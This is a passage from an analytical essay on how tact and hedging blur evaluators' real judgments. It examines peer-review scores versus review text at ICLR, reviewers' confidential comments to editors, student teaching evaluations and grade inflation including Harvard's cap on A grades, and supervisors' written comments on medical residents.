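| To be cautious in case of error | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Of the 58 understatements, 45 came from people who wanted to be tactful or cautious, so an understatement was a fairly good sign of one of those motives. But the motives did not reliably lead to understatement. A listener who assumed the risk was higher than it sounded whenever they knew the speaker was being tactful would have been wrong 61% of the time.

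### Reading one sentence both ways

Suppose a reviewer of a market report writes, "The sample may be too small to support the forecast." If that is true, the report's score should be four points lower on a ten-point scale. A reviewer who writes "may" out of doubt might think there is a 50% chance that the sample is too small, while one who writes it out of tact might be 95% sure. On average, the criticism should lower the score by 2.0 points in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

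A reader who can't tell which reviewer wrote the sentence could deduct an amount between the two. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a 2001 count of American English that found 39% of probability terms were used to manage face. If the same share applied to reviews, the best single deduction would be 2.0 + 0.39 × 1.8, or about 2.7 points.

| How the reader treats every "may" | Points deducted | Error if the reviewer was doubtful | Error if the reviewer was tactful |
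|---|---|---|---|
| As doubt | 2.0 | None | 1.8 too few |
| As tact | 3.8 | 1.8 too many | None |
| As a 39% chance of tact | 2.7 | 0.7 too many | 1.1 too few |

Treating every hedge as doubt underweights a tactful reviewer's criticism by almost half, while treating every hedge as tact nearly doubles the weight of a doubtful reviewer's criticism. Averaging the two readings gives the right total over many reviews but the wrong deduction for each one. If 39% of hedges are tactful, reading them all as doubt deducts 0.7 points too few on average, and reading them all as tact deducts 1.1 too many. Reading hedges literally, as doubt, is therefore the safer of the two simple rules unless more than half of them are tactful.

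The two readings also call for different responses. If the reviewer is unsure, somebody should check the sample, but if the reviewer is certain and just being polite, the freelancer should start collecting more data.

### Which cues help

A hedge is more likely to signal tact if the writer could easily have known the answer, as the English tutor could with the semicolon. This test is less helpful for forecasts or for work outside the writer's expertise, where doubt is always plausible.

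The number of hedges also carries some information. Clelland and Haigh had a new group of people read one letter each and rate how certain the specialist was. The readers gave a rating of 75 out of 100 when the specialist was meant to be certain and 56 when not. They picked up part of the difference, but were far from treating one group of specialists as certain and the other as uncertain. Their ratings did not differ significantly between letters addressed to the patient and letters addressed to the doctor.

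The deafness experiment showed that readers rely heavily on severity, but it involved no real doctor whose opinion could confirm their interpretations. Severity can also make a writer's wording stronger. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, gave 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia scenarios with stated likelihoods. Overall, participants chose higher likelihood categories for severe impacts than for mild ones at the same stated likelihood. In the main study, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines.

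Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters exaggerate because underestimating a disaster is so harmful, and they expect politeness to matter less in official warnings than in conversation. A referee who warns an editor about a possibly fatal error may exaggerate for the same reason. An editor who assumes the referee is understating the problem would then exaggerate it further.

Even a reader who recognises tact may not correct for it. In *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of Health Information* (2022), Clelland found that people considered it tactful to say that "a few" patients suffer a severe side effect, but did not infer that the side effect was more likely. The results for "possibly" may therefore not apply to every hedge.

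Knowing a writer's habits helps a little in telling doubt from tact. In Sirota and Juanchich's experiment, people who gave one reason for their wording about the car were somewhat more likely to give the same reason about the shares. The association was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reader who identified a reviewer's motive correctly once could easily misjudge it the next time. A writer's word habits may be easier to learn. The tutor who dominated Lee's corpus used "might" about three times as often per word as the other tutors, who used it only three times in total.

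Some phrases have a fairly settled meaning. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* reports that people tend to hear "not happy" as "sad", but "not sad" as somewhere between happy and sad. By the same pattern, a freelancer who reads that the argument is "not clear" should probably take it to mean "unclear".

Replacing a hedge with a number doesn't remove the ambiguity. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, found that people who think a speaker is being polite adjust even a stated probability upwards.

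## How far do peer reviewers' words diverge from their scores?

Peer review is a good place to measure the gap between tone and judgment because the same person usually writes a report on a manuscript and gives it a score or recommendation. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can compare words and scores for thousands of papers.

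Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, compared how well reviewers' scores and words predicted acceptance for more than 30,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2025. Each paper had several reviewers, who since 2022 have scored it 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 means "marginally reject" and 6 means "marginally accept". Wen trained programs on the 2022–2024 submissions and tested them on those from 2025. The best program using only scores was right 91% of the time, and the best using only text was right 81% of the time. Even the reviews of rejected papers contained more positive words than negative ones, and Wen concluded that politeness was hiding the bad news.

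Politeness is only one possible cause of that ten-point gap, and some of the others have nothing to do with how reviewers write.

### What the 91% and the 81% compare

ICLR accepted about 32% of the 2025 papers in Wen's data, so a program that predicted rejection for every paper would be right 68% of the time. Predicting from scores raises that by 23 points, and predicting from the reviews' text raises it by 13, to 81%. By this measure the text is less useful than 81% suggests, because it gives little more than half the improvement that scores give.

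But the two figures come from different kinds of program. The 91% comes from a small neural network trained on past ICLR decisions, and the 81% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that read the reviews' "weaknesses" sections without such training. Wen also gave language models the scores alone, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Program | Scores only | Text only (best result) | Gap |
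|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 78% | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 8 |
| Best trained program | 91% | 73% | 18 |

Gemini does only three points worse with text than with scores, and Qwen-turbo does slightly better. The table slightly overstates how well text performs, because it shows each model's best result from three inputs: the whole review, the weaknesses, or the strengths and weaknesses together. When all four language models get the same input, text averages between 74% and 77%, depending on the input, compared with 82% for scores, a gap of five to eight points.

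Even these figures are rough. Wen reports every language model's accuracy as a whole percentage, which may mean that each model judged only 100 papers. If so, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

Some of the headline gap therefore comes from comparing a trained program with an untrained one. A simple rule that accepts every paper with an average score above 5.8 is right 90.65% of the time. GPT-5 is right 86% of the time from the same scores, presumably because it hasn't been trained on the cut-off. The same problem would arise with text, because a model may correctly identify that the reviewers found a paper decent but unexciting and still misjudge whether that is good enough for ICLR.

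The trained programs seem to support Wen better, since those using the text did 18 points worse than those using the scores. However, the text programs were fairly basic. One weighted words by how often they occurred, and another, SciBERT, could process only the weaknesses section because whole reviews were too long for it. They were trained on about 15,500 papers, which is plenty for finding a cut-off for an average score but not much for learning to interpret several long technical reports. Wen did not train a large language model on the reviews.

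The results for scores and text together also suggest that the programs interpret text poorly. A program given both can ignore the text, so it should do at least as well as one given only the scores. Yet the best trained program with both inputs was right 87% of the time, four points worse than with scores alone. Wen takes this as a sign that the text is full of noise, but a better program would have learned to disregard the noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, improved from 81% to 85% when given the weaknesses as well as the scores.

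### Acceptance is not the reviewer's judgment

Scores predict acceptance partly because they influence area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend which papers to accept and who can see the scores. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, describe scores as increasingly the main basis for decisions at machine-learning conferences. Even if every reviewer wrote with complete candour, scores would still predict acceptance better than the text as long as chairs gave the scores more weight.

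Authors react to scores too. Wen counts a paper as rejected if its authors withdrew it after receiving reviews, and such withdrawals make up at least 2,871 of the 7,813 rejections in 2025, or 37%. An author who receives three scores of 3 may well withdraw before any chair decides. Reviewers can also change their scores after authors reply. The scores in Wen's data may include those changes, which the text of an initial review can't reflect.

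A better test of decoupling is to predict reviewers' scores from their words. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 do this from the written parts of human reviews, using about 100 papers from each of three conferences. The correlation between predicted and actual scores (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.74 for ICLR 2025, 0.78 for NeurIPS 2024 and 0.68 for ICML 2025. The words accounted for between 47% and 61% of the variation in scores. Teo and colleagues appear to have averaged the reviews of each paper, which cancels out some individual quirks, so a single review's score is probably harder to predict from its words.

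Reviewers disagree with one another much more than that. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found that one reviewer's score for an ICLR 2024 paper correlated only 0.41 with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4.1 was given all of a paper's reviews. Still, an author would probably learn more about how a paper did from reading every review than from seeing one of the scores.

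Besides politeness, words can fail to reveal a score because reviewers use rating scales differently, as Dycke and colleagues (2022) point out in *NLPeer*. Two people who write much the same report may give a 5 and a 6. Standards also differ between research areas. Xu and colleagues compared acceptance rates between pairs of topics for papers that scored about 5.0 in 2026, and found a median difference of 6.2 percentage points. The papers may have differed in quality despite their similar scores, but a 5 clearly doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, so the score is also an imperfect measure of private judgment.

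A review's text may sometimes be a better guide than its score. In *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews*, Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2020) compared reviewers whose scores agreed with the chair's decision with those whose scores did not. The reviewers who disagreed were generally less confident, and the sentiment of their text matched their own scores less closely. They may have been hiding their opinions behind polite words. Or the chairs may have read the reports and discounted scores that the text didn't support, in which case the scores were misleading.

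The correlation also would not change if every reviewer wrote as though the paper deserved one point more than the score they gave it, even though GPT-4.1's predictions would all be a point too high.

### Positive words about rejected papers

Wen also measured the sentiment of reviewers' comments on 33 aspects of a paper, such as its originality or its choice of data, using a list of positive and negative words and a program that analyses grammar. Average sentiment towards rejected papers was positive in all six broad categories of aspects, and more than 60% of comments were positive for nearly every aspect.

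Some of that praise is probably sincere. ICLR reviews have sections for strengths as well as weaknesses, and a reviewer can think that a paper is original and well written but still wrong. Teo and colleagues note that reviewers increasingly use language models to cope with their workload, so some of the praise may not be in the reviewer's own words.

Some of this apparent praise may be criticism. A word list could count "stronger" and "clearer" as positive in "The paper needs stronger baselines and a clearer explanation." Word lists can also mistake neutral terms for negative ones. *Survey on open peer review* had to exclude phrases ending in "blind" from its analysis of comments because its word list treated "blind" as negative.

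Luo, Feliciani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing sentiments in peer review reports*, studied reviews of grant proposals at two funding agencies. Sentiment coded by hand correlated more strongly with scores and rankings than sentiment measured by two word-list programs. The hand-coded sentiment also predicted quite accurately which proposals the agencies funded, while the programs were only moderately accurate. A study that relies on a word list will therefore overstate the gap between tone and judgment.

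Another alternative to a word list is to train a program on sentences that people have labelled. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, then applied the program to 39,280 reports for the Swiss National Science Foundation. Compared with reports in the life sciences, those in the social sciences and humanities were more critical, and those in mathematics, the natural sciences and technology were more positive. Unless proposals are better in some fields than in others, a reader has to know how reviewers in a field usually write to interpret their praise.

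Praise can hide a reviewer's verdict only if bad papers get about as much of it as good ones. Wen argues that they do, focusing on what the study calls "hard samples", papers that ICLR rejected although the text-based programs predicted it would accept them. Their reviews were closer in sentiment to those of clearly accepted papers (a difference of 0.042) than to those of clearly rejected ones (0.056).

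But the hard samples' scores put them in almost the same position as the reviewers' words did. Clearly accepted papers averaged 6.77, hard samples 5.63 and clearly rejected papers 4.41, so the hard samples' scores were also slightly closer to those of the accepted papers (1.14 points away) than to those of the rejected ones (1.22 points away).

Wen also found that hard samples tended to have one unusually low score, and calls this a veto effect. For example, a paper with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 3 averages 5.75. Three of its four reviewers lean towards accepting it, so mostly favourable text accurately reflects their opinions. If the chair sides with the fourth reviewer, a program that reads the text will get the decision wrong even if nobody has been polite. Wen suggests that the low-scoring reviewer's politeness conceals the fatal objection, but the reported results combine all the reviews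 of a paper, so they can't show how that reviewer wrote.

Tone varies with the verdict in much larger collections too. *Large-scale language analysis of peer review reports* (Buljan, Garcia-Costa and colleagues, 2020) analysed 472,449 reports from 61 journals. Three sentiment programs all rated reports recommending acceptance as the most positive, followed by those recommending minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The recommendation affected the language more than the research area or the reviewer's gender did. *Linguistic analysis reveals the hidden details of research grant proposal peer review* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2018) found a similar pattern in grant panels, where the frequency of positive and negative evaluation words correlates with applicants' final scores.

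So reviewers do word their reports on good and bad papers differently, but it is less clear how well anyone could guess a recommendation from a single report. A referee of Buljan and colleagues' article, in comments published by *eLife*, objected that comparing group averages overlooks the variation within each group. Two groups can have reliably different averages and still overlap almost completely. Buljan and colleagues then added a more detailed statistical model, but acknowledged that their significant results might be partly due to the large number of reports.

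Another difficulty is that reviewers who make different recommendations are usually writing about different papers. Glonti, Hren and colleagues (2017), in *Linguistic Features in Peer Reviewer Reports*, largely avoided this by using 440 reports from a trial in which reviewers for *The BMJ*, a medical journal, assessed three manuscripts. The 330 reports that recommended rejection had a less positive tone than the 110 that recommended acceptance, so the reviewers' disapproval did show. The reports recommending rejection were also more tentative, as one would expect if the reviewers were hedging out of tact.

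### Politeness and favourability

Sentiment scores don't distinguish a reviewer who likes a paper from one who dislikes it but is polite. *ChatGPT identifies gender disparities in scientific peer review* (2023), also published in *eLife*, tried to separate the two by having ChatGPT score 572 reviews of neuroscience papers for both favourability and politeness, each from −100 to +100. About 90% of the reviews were favourable, and all but one were polite.

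ChatGPT's scores seem reasonable. Making a neutral review ruder or more negative changed the matching score. ChatGPT's ratings of a small set of reviews also correlated well with the average ratings of seven human readers, although the individual readers' ratings varied a lot.

These reviewers were more polite when their reviews were more favourable, and a curve relating the politeness and favourability scores accounted for 60% of the variation. A review's politeness therefore gave some indication of the reviewer's opinion. If reviewers had used politeness to disguise a low opinion, they should have been most polite about the papers they liked least.

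This evidence has two weaknesses. *Nature Communications* had accepted all 200 papers, so the sample leaves out reviews of rejected papers, where polite wording could have hidden the most criticism. ChatGPT also produced both scores, and it may rate any criticism as slightly impolite.

Hedging is a clearer sign that reviewers soften their wording. Many conferences ask reviewers to rate their confidence in their own review from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, compared these ratings with the text of about 34,000 reviews and concluded that the two were highly consistent. The most confident reviewers wrote an average of 511 words, compared with 239 for the least confident.

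The results for hedging don't fit that conclusion so well. The most confident reviewers, who called themselves absolutely certain, hedged about 5 sentences out of 27 (19%), and the least confident, who were guessing, hedged about 2 out of 12 (17%). These counts are rounded averages, so the shares are practically the same. Similarly, the people playing medical specialists in Clelland and Haigh's experiment hedged even when they were meant to be sure of the diagnosis. Among the most confident reviewers, 71% of the opinions in hedged sentences were negative, compared with 61% among the least confident.

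Confident reviewers may hedge their criticisms out of tact or habit. The list of hedge words that Wu and colleagues used to check the sentences includes "can", "if" and "some", which often don't weaken a claim. The study concerns certainty, so it can't show whether reviewers make bad papers sound good.

### What reviewers tell editors but not authors

Many journals let reviewers add comments that only the editors see. Comparing these with the comments to authors is the most direct test of politeness, because the same person writes about the same manuscript for two audiences.

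O'Brien, Artino and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in peer review*, compared what reviewers for *Perspectives on Medical Education* told the editor with what they told the authors. Of 358 reviews, 176 included comments to the editor. The researchers looked at the 86 reviews that recommended rejection, where they expected the most discrepancies. They reported that the tone of the two sets of comments matched in 91% of these reviews and the content in 80%. They counted content as different if the reviewer raised concerns with the editor but not with the authors.

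These percentages overstate the agreement, because O'Brien and colleagues counted 38 of the 86 reviews as matching even though the reviewer had written nothing to the editor. Without those 38, the figures fall to 85% for tone and 65% for content. *Transparency in peer review*, a preLights summary of the preprint, gives these lower figures.

Of the 48 reviews with comments to both the editor and the authors, seven (15%) differed in tone, and in all seven the reviewer was harsher in the comments to the editor. With so few reviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. Content differed in 17 reviews, so these reviewers more often left something out than changed their tone, as Alempaki, Burdea and Read's experiment on deception would suggest.

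Some of the 17 reviewers clearly held back criticism. One told the editor, "I don't find the findings meaningful," and another doubted that the journal's readers would be interested. Others had only asked the editor whether their review was too harsh, or had commented on the journal's procedures.

A third told the editor that the manuscript was "not suitable for publication" but suggested improvements to the authors. Many reviewers who seem two-faced in this way may simply be following instructions. *Supporting Effective Peer Review at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science*, a guide for another journal's reviewers, tells them to leave their recommendation out of the comments to authors but to make sure the comments support it, so an author should be able to infer the verdict.

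Confidential comments to the editor are also an imperfect record of what reviewers privately think. Editors can read both texts, and guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, ask reviewers to keep the two consistent. A reviewer who overpraises a paper to its authors may therefore overpraise it to the editor too, and comparing the texts would not reveal this. On the other hand, comments to the editor averaged 77 words and comments to authors 433. A short note has less room for praise and may sound harsher just because of its length.

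### How much politeness can explain

The ten-point gap between scores and text shrinks to between five and eight points when the same language models process both. The remaining gap reflects a mix of politeness, the influence of scores on chairs and authors, differences in how reviewers use the scale, and the models' reading errors. No study has separated these causes.

The editor comments allow a rough independent estimate. Suppose that three reviewers all want to reject a paper, that each has a 15% chance of softening the tone, and that a softened review always makes the reader think the reviewer wants to accept. The chance that at least two of the three soften their reviews is about 6%. Since ICLR rejects 68% of papers, a reader who went with the majority would get about 4% of all decisions wrong because of politeness.

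Four points probably overstates the effect of changes in tone, because a softer review rarely sounds like an acceptance. But the estimate doesn't include criticism that reviewers omitted, and it uses a rate from one medical education journal. Across the plausible range of 7% to 27%, the estimate varies from 1 to 12 points. Politeness most likely accounts for a few of the ten points, and the evidence doesn't support Wen's description of it as the primary cause.

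A more decisive study would have the same reviewers write two reports of equal length, one for the authors and one for the editor alone. Readers who didn't know which was which could then guess the score from each. If they guessed more accurately from the editor's version, the difference would show how much reviewers hide from authors.

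## What do teaching evaluations and course grades show?

Teachers and students assess each other, whereas referees rarely depend on the authors they assess. Teachers grade students' work, and near the end of a course students fill in a form rating the teaching, often on a five-point scale with room for comments. Universities use these ratings in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion, which gives teachers a reason to grade leniently. Students usually submit the form before they get their final grade, so any who reward generous grading are responding to their marks so far and the grade they expect.

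Students have less to gain from leniency because teaching evaluations are normally anonymous. In a seminar of six, though, a teacher may be able to guess who wrote what.

### Why high grades and high ratings go together

If students who get high grades also give high ratings, leniency is only one possible reason.

| Explanation | How it works | If teachers graded the same work more strictly |
|---|---|---|
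| Reward | Students repay generous grades with generous ratings | Ratings would fall |
| Learning | Students of good teachers learn more, so they earn higher grades and give higher ratings | Ratings would stay the same |
| Different students or courses | Keen students do well and enjoy the course, whoever teaches it | Ratings would stay the same |

Class size could explain some of the correlation between grades and ratings. The University of Toronto (2025) analysed 967,817 of its own course surveys and found a correlation of −0.40 between course size and average rating, so smaller courses tended to be rated higher. If smaller courses also tend to have higher grades, grades and ratings will rise together even if neither affects the other.

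In 2004, Wellesley College in Massachusetts capped the average grade in most courses at a B+. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared departments that had been grading above the cap, in the humanities and social sciences, with economics and the sciences, where grades already met it. Professors in the high-grading departments complied by giving fewer students top grades, and their ratings from students fell.

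This is good evidence for the reward explanation, because the policy changed the grades and wasn't meant to change the teaching. It isn't conclusive, however. The affected departments also lost enrolments, so somewhat different students filled in the forms, and some may have been protesting against the cap. A lower rating after a B may also be sincere, because a disappointing grade can make a student think less of the teacher.

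### Whether better teachers get higher ratings

Researchers usually test ratings by comparing sections of a large course, which are parallel groups with different teachers but the same final exam. If students rate good teachers highly, the sections with the best ratings should also do best in the exam. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen put the average correlation between ratings and exam results at 0.43, and defenders of ratings cited it for decades.

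Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argued that this figure was mostly an artifact of small studies. Many studies covered fewer than ten sections, and with so few, only a very large correlation is statistically significant. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to report large correlations. One with five sections reported 0.89. Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and estimated what the correlation would be without this bias.

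| Studies | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| The 34 that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. The second row supports this conclusion, but the first doesn't quite, since its interval excludes zero. The second row is better evidence because students in most of these studies were not randomly assigned to sections, and more able students may have picked the more popular teachers.

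Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided that problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses. Their data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. In introductory calculus, every section had the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divided the marking by question, so that one professor marked every student's answer to a given question. A lenient professor therefore had almost no way to raise his or her own students' marks. Carrell and West also followed the students into later compulsory courses that built on calculus, such as engineering.

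Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth for ratings. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that some taught to it while others spent time on a deeper understanding that only helped students later.

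The result for later courses is less certain than the rankings suggest. The variances and covariance in Carrell and West's main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between a professor's effects on calculus and on later courses, and the covariance isn't significantly different from zero. The correlation is −0.68 in the smoothed estimates used for the rankings, which pull each professor's results towards the average. It is safer to conclude that high ratings were not a sign of lasting learning than that students gave professors lower ratings for producing it.

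The same data suggest that the low correlations in the meta-analysis are weaker evidence against student ratings than they seem. A calculus professor who was one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by only about 0.05 standard deviations. In a section of 20 students, chance differences in which students are enrolled move the average mark by about 0.22 standard deviations (1 divided by the square root of 20). So even ratings that measured teaching perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.23 with the exam results of single sections. If researchers could remove half of the variation in marks by controlling for ability, the maximum would rise to about 0.31. Student ratings should therefore be judged against a maximum of 0.2 or 0.3, not 1. They do badly even by that standard, since the upper limit of the estimate for studies with controls is 0.07.

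Research at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random, had a similar result to the Air Force study. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) measured teachers by how well their students did in later courses, and found that the more effective teachers got lower ratings. They estimate that students with the best teachers later outperformed those with the worst by about 43% of a standard deviation on average.

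Braga and colleagues' explanation is that students rate a course by how satisfied they were with it, which needn't match how much they learned. As support, they found that ratings also vary with the weather. Ratings agreed better with teachers' effectiveness in classes with more high-skill students.

Comparing ratings with exam results tests how well students judge teaching. None of this evidence shows that students are too polite to write what they think, since a student who enjoyed an easy course can sincerely give it five out of five.

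### How defenders of ratings reply

The University of Toronto defends its surveys with much the same distinction. Its report describes them as a measure of students' reported learning experiences, not of teaching quality or effectiveness. The surveys do fairly well on that narrower claim. Students in the same course tend to give similar ratings, and 14 to 18 responses are enough for a reliable average. But this agreement doesn't show what students are rating, since they could agree because a lecturer is clear or because a lecturer is funny. On average, only 40% of students in a course respond. The university advises against using the surveys as the sole basis for high-stakes decisions.

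In *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, Benton and Li (2019) attack the critics' research. They work for the IDEA Center, which develops student rating forms. They object that Carrell and West give no evidence for their claim that professors can inflate grades to get better ratings. This is a fair criticism of Carrell and West's introduction, and the calculus results couldn't have tested the claim because the professors marked jointly. But the criticism doesn't affect the finding about later courses, and Benton and Li don't dispute the random assignment behind that finding.

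Benton and Li's criticism of *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, by Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, carries more weight. The study used data from a French university where the assignment of teachers was as good as random. Benton and Li point out that it gave no evidence that the final exam reliably measured learning. If it didn't, ratings could fail to match the exam results because the exam was poor.

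Benton and Li also cite a positive example from Benton's own research. In one course, students who reported more progress on its main objectives did better in four out of five exams, while their reported progress on unimportant objectives was almost unrelated to their results. This suggests that students know roughly how much they have learned, although those with good marks may have inferred from them that they had made progress. The study also compares students who had the same teacher, so it can't show whether they would rate a better teacher more highly.

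Other defenders, such as Linse (2017), argue that universities' misuse of ratings doesn't make the ratings useless. They are right, and students are well placed to report whether a teacher turned up on time or returned their essays. But that doesn't justify treating an average of 4.3 as evidence of better teaching than an average of 4.1.

### Whether comments match the scores

Students' comments broadly agree with their ratings. *Exploring Relationships Between Qualitative Student Evaluation Comments and Quantitative Instructor Ratings* (2025) is the largest of these studies, with 286,203 comments from a US research university. Between 2011 and 2024, students there answered the request "Please comment on this person's teaching" and rated the teacher from 1 to 5. A program sorted the wording into 11 themes. Nine were favourable, such as engaging lectures or timely feedback, and two were critical: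 boring, disorganised lectures, and poor teaching and course design. In this study, favourable themes went with higher scores for both male and female teachers.

The program used the scores when it estimated which themes each comment contained, so this was not an independent test of whether a reader could infer the score from the comment. Comments and scores can also match without being candid, because a student who wants to be nice to a struggling new lecturer can be nice in both.

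Gender and culture may also affect the comments students write and the scores they give, and correcting only for politeness would miss any such effect. In *Relationships between numerical score and free text comments in student evaluations*, Kim, Ke and colleagues linked comments to scores at an Australian university and concluded that gender and culture both had an influence.

Anonymous comments can also be harsher than the writer's real opinion. A student who thinks a lecturer is mediocre may write "worst teacher I've ever had" after a bad exam, knowing that nobody will ask them to defend it. Some comments are abusive, but Tucker (2014), in *Student evaluation surveys*, searched the comments in an Australian university's survey for offensive language and found that only a very small share were abusive or unprofessional.

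A student who writes an abusive comment may really despise the lecturer. But if the student is exaggerating, a reader who corrects for politeness will assume an even harsher opinion and end up further from what the student thinks. The same happens when a referee overstates a flaw.

### Harvard's limit on A grades

Teachers' grades also pool at the top, and Harvard is a conspicuous case. An October 2025 faculty report, described in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, found that A's, not counting A-minuses, rose from 24% of undergraduate letter grades in 2005 to 60% in 2025. Rinard's *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026) reports that the share of students getting A's in philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year.

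Better work could explain some of the rise, but the philosophy figure went from 41% to 54% in a single year, 2020–21, and students are unlikely to have improved that quickly.

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20% of students plus four. According to GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026), a class of 20 could have eight A's and a class of 80 could have 20, which is 40% and 25% of students respectively. A class of five could still give everybody an A. Courses can opt out if they grade students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty also voted to award internal honours by students' average percentile rank instead of their grade average, so students have one less reason to look for lenient teachers.

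The limit takes effect in autumn 2027, and the faculty will review it after three years. Harvard's dean of undergraduate education has urged teachers to follow it this autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that music and other performance classes are replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete criteria, or considering dropping letter grades.

One argument for a common limit is that a teacher who becomes stricter alone is worse off for it. In the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*, Alisha Holland, who co-chaired the committee behind the proposal, argued that junior staff, women and minorities understand this best, and that a cap "binds us all equally". But the cap will affect some teachers much more than others, because about 60% of courses already meet it. Wellesley's cap was uneven in the same way, so Harvard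 professors who have to cut their grades may also see their ratings fall.

The committee expected the change to reduce A's to about 35% of grades. Employers would then learn more from an A than they do now, but they could learn less from an A-minus. Harvard hasn't limited A-minuses, so students who just miss an A under the new rules may get the same grade as those who would have had an A-minus anyway. The limit also applies course by course, so the same essay could earn an A in a weak class and an A-minus in a strong one.

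## How do supervisors write about the people they supervise?

Unlike students, who usually rate their teachers anonymously, a supervisor signs an appraisal and may have to work with the employee the next day. The appraisal also goes on file, where other people use it to decide on training, pay or promotion. The supervisor is therefore writing for both the employee and these other readers in the same few sentences.

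Researchers have studied such comments most closely in hospitals. Residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, move between wards and supervisors during the year. In Canada, supervisors complete an in-training evaluation report on each resident at the end of a rotation. The internal medicine programme at the University of Toronto used a form with 19 items rated on a five-point scale and a comment box that asked for both strengths and areas for improvement.

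### Comments on strong and weak residents

In *Hedging to save face* (2015), Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues collected the reports on 63 first-year residents in that programme and compared comments about the highest-rated residents with comments about the lowest-rated. One researcher marked the politeness strategies that Brown and Levinson describe, line by line, and discussed the coding with a colleague.

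Hedging was the most common strategy, appearing in 94% of comments on low-rated residents and 71% of those on high-rated ones. One supervisor wrote that a resident "could have been a little more rapid in starting the clinic" rather than the clearer "should have been more rapid".

Other kinds of wording separated the two groups better. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of comments about each group, so a blind guess would be right half the time.

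| Wording | Example | Low-rated | High-rated | Chance that a comment containing it is about a low-rated resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hedge | "fairly independently" | 94% | 71% | 57% |
| Hedge that limits the writer's certainty | "as far as I have been able to observe" | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| Hedge that credits the view to others | "no weaknesses were identified" | 39% | 23% | 63% |
| Faint praise | "solid", "met expectations" | 41% | 15% | 73% |
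| Compliment | "a real pleasure to work with" | 27% | 53% | 34% |
| Emphatic praise | "absolutely outstanding" | 2% | About 33% | About 6% |

Supervisors hedged about nearly everybody, so readers can learn almost nothing from a hedge alone. A comment without hedges is more informative. Only 6% of comments on low-rated residents had none, compared with 29% of those on high-rated residents. If the two groups had equal numbers of comments, 83% of the unhedged ones would be about high-rated residents.

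Emphatic praise is the best clue to which residents are strong. These supervisors were polite about weak residents but hardly ever called one a superstar, so their politeness did not amount to pooling, or describing weak and strong residents alike. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out the residents in the middle, whose comments are presumably harder to tell apart.

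The 94% figure also overstates how often supervisors disguised criticism, because the researchers defined hedges broadly. They counted "good judgment for level of training", which may be what the supervisor meant, since a first-year resident isn't expected to have a consultant's judgment. They also counted "clearly making an effort", on the grounds that "clearly" implies anyone would agree. One supervisor mentioned having worked with the resident for only about two weeks, which helps readers decide how much weight to give the opinion. The comments were anonymous, so nobody could ask the writers what they had meant.

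In an experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervising general practitioners assessed residents' diagnoses in six fictitious cases. They used politeness strategies in 50% of their negative feedback and 15% of their positive feedback. The same supervisors gave both kinds, so the difference can't be due to some supervisors being more polite than others. Whether the patient's case had turned out well or badly made no significant difference.

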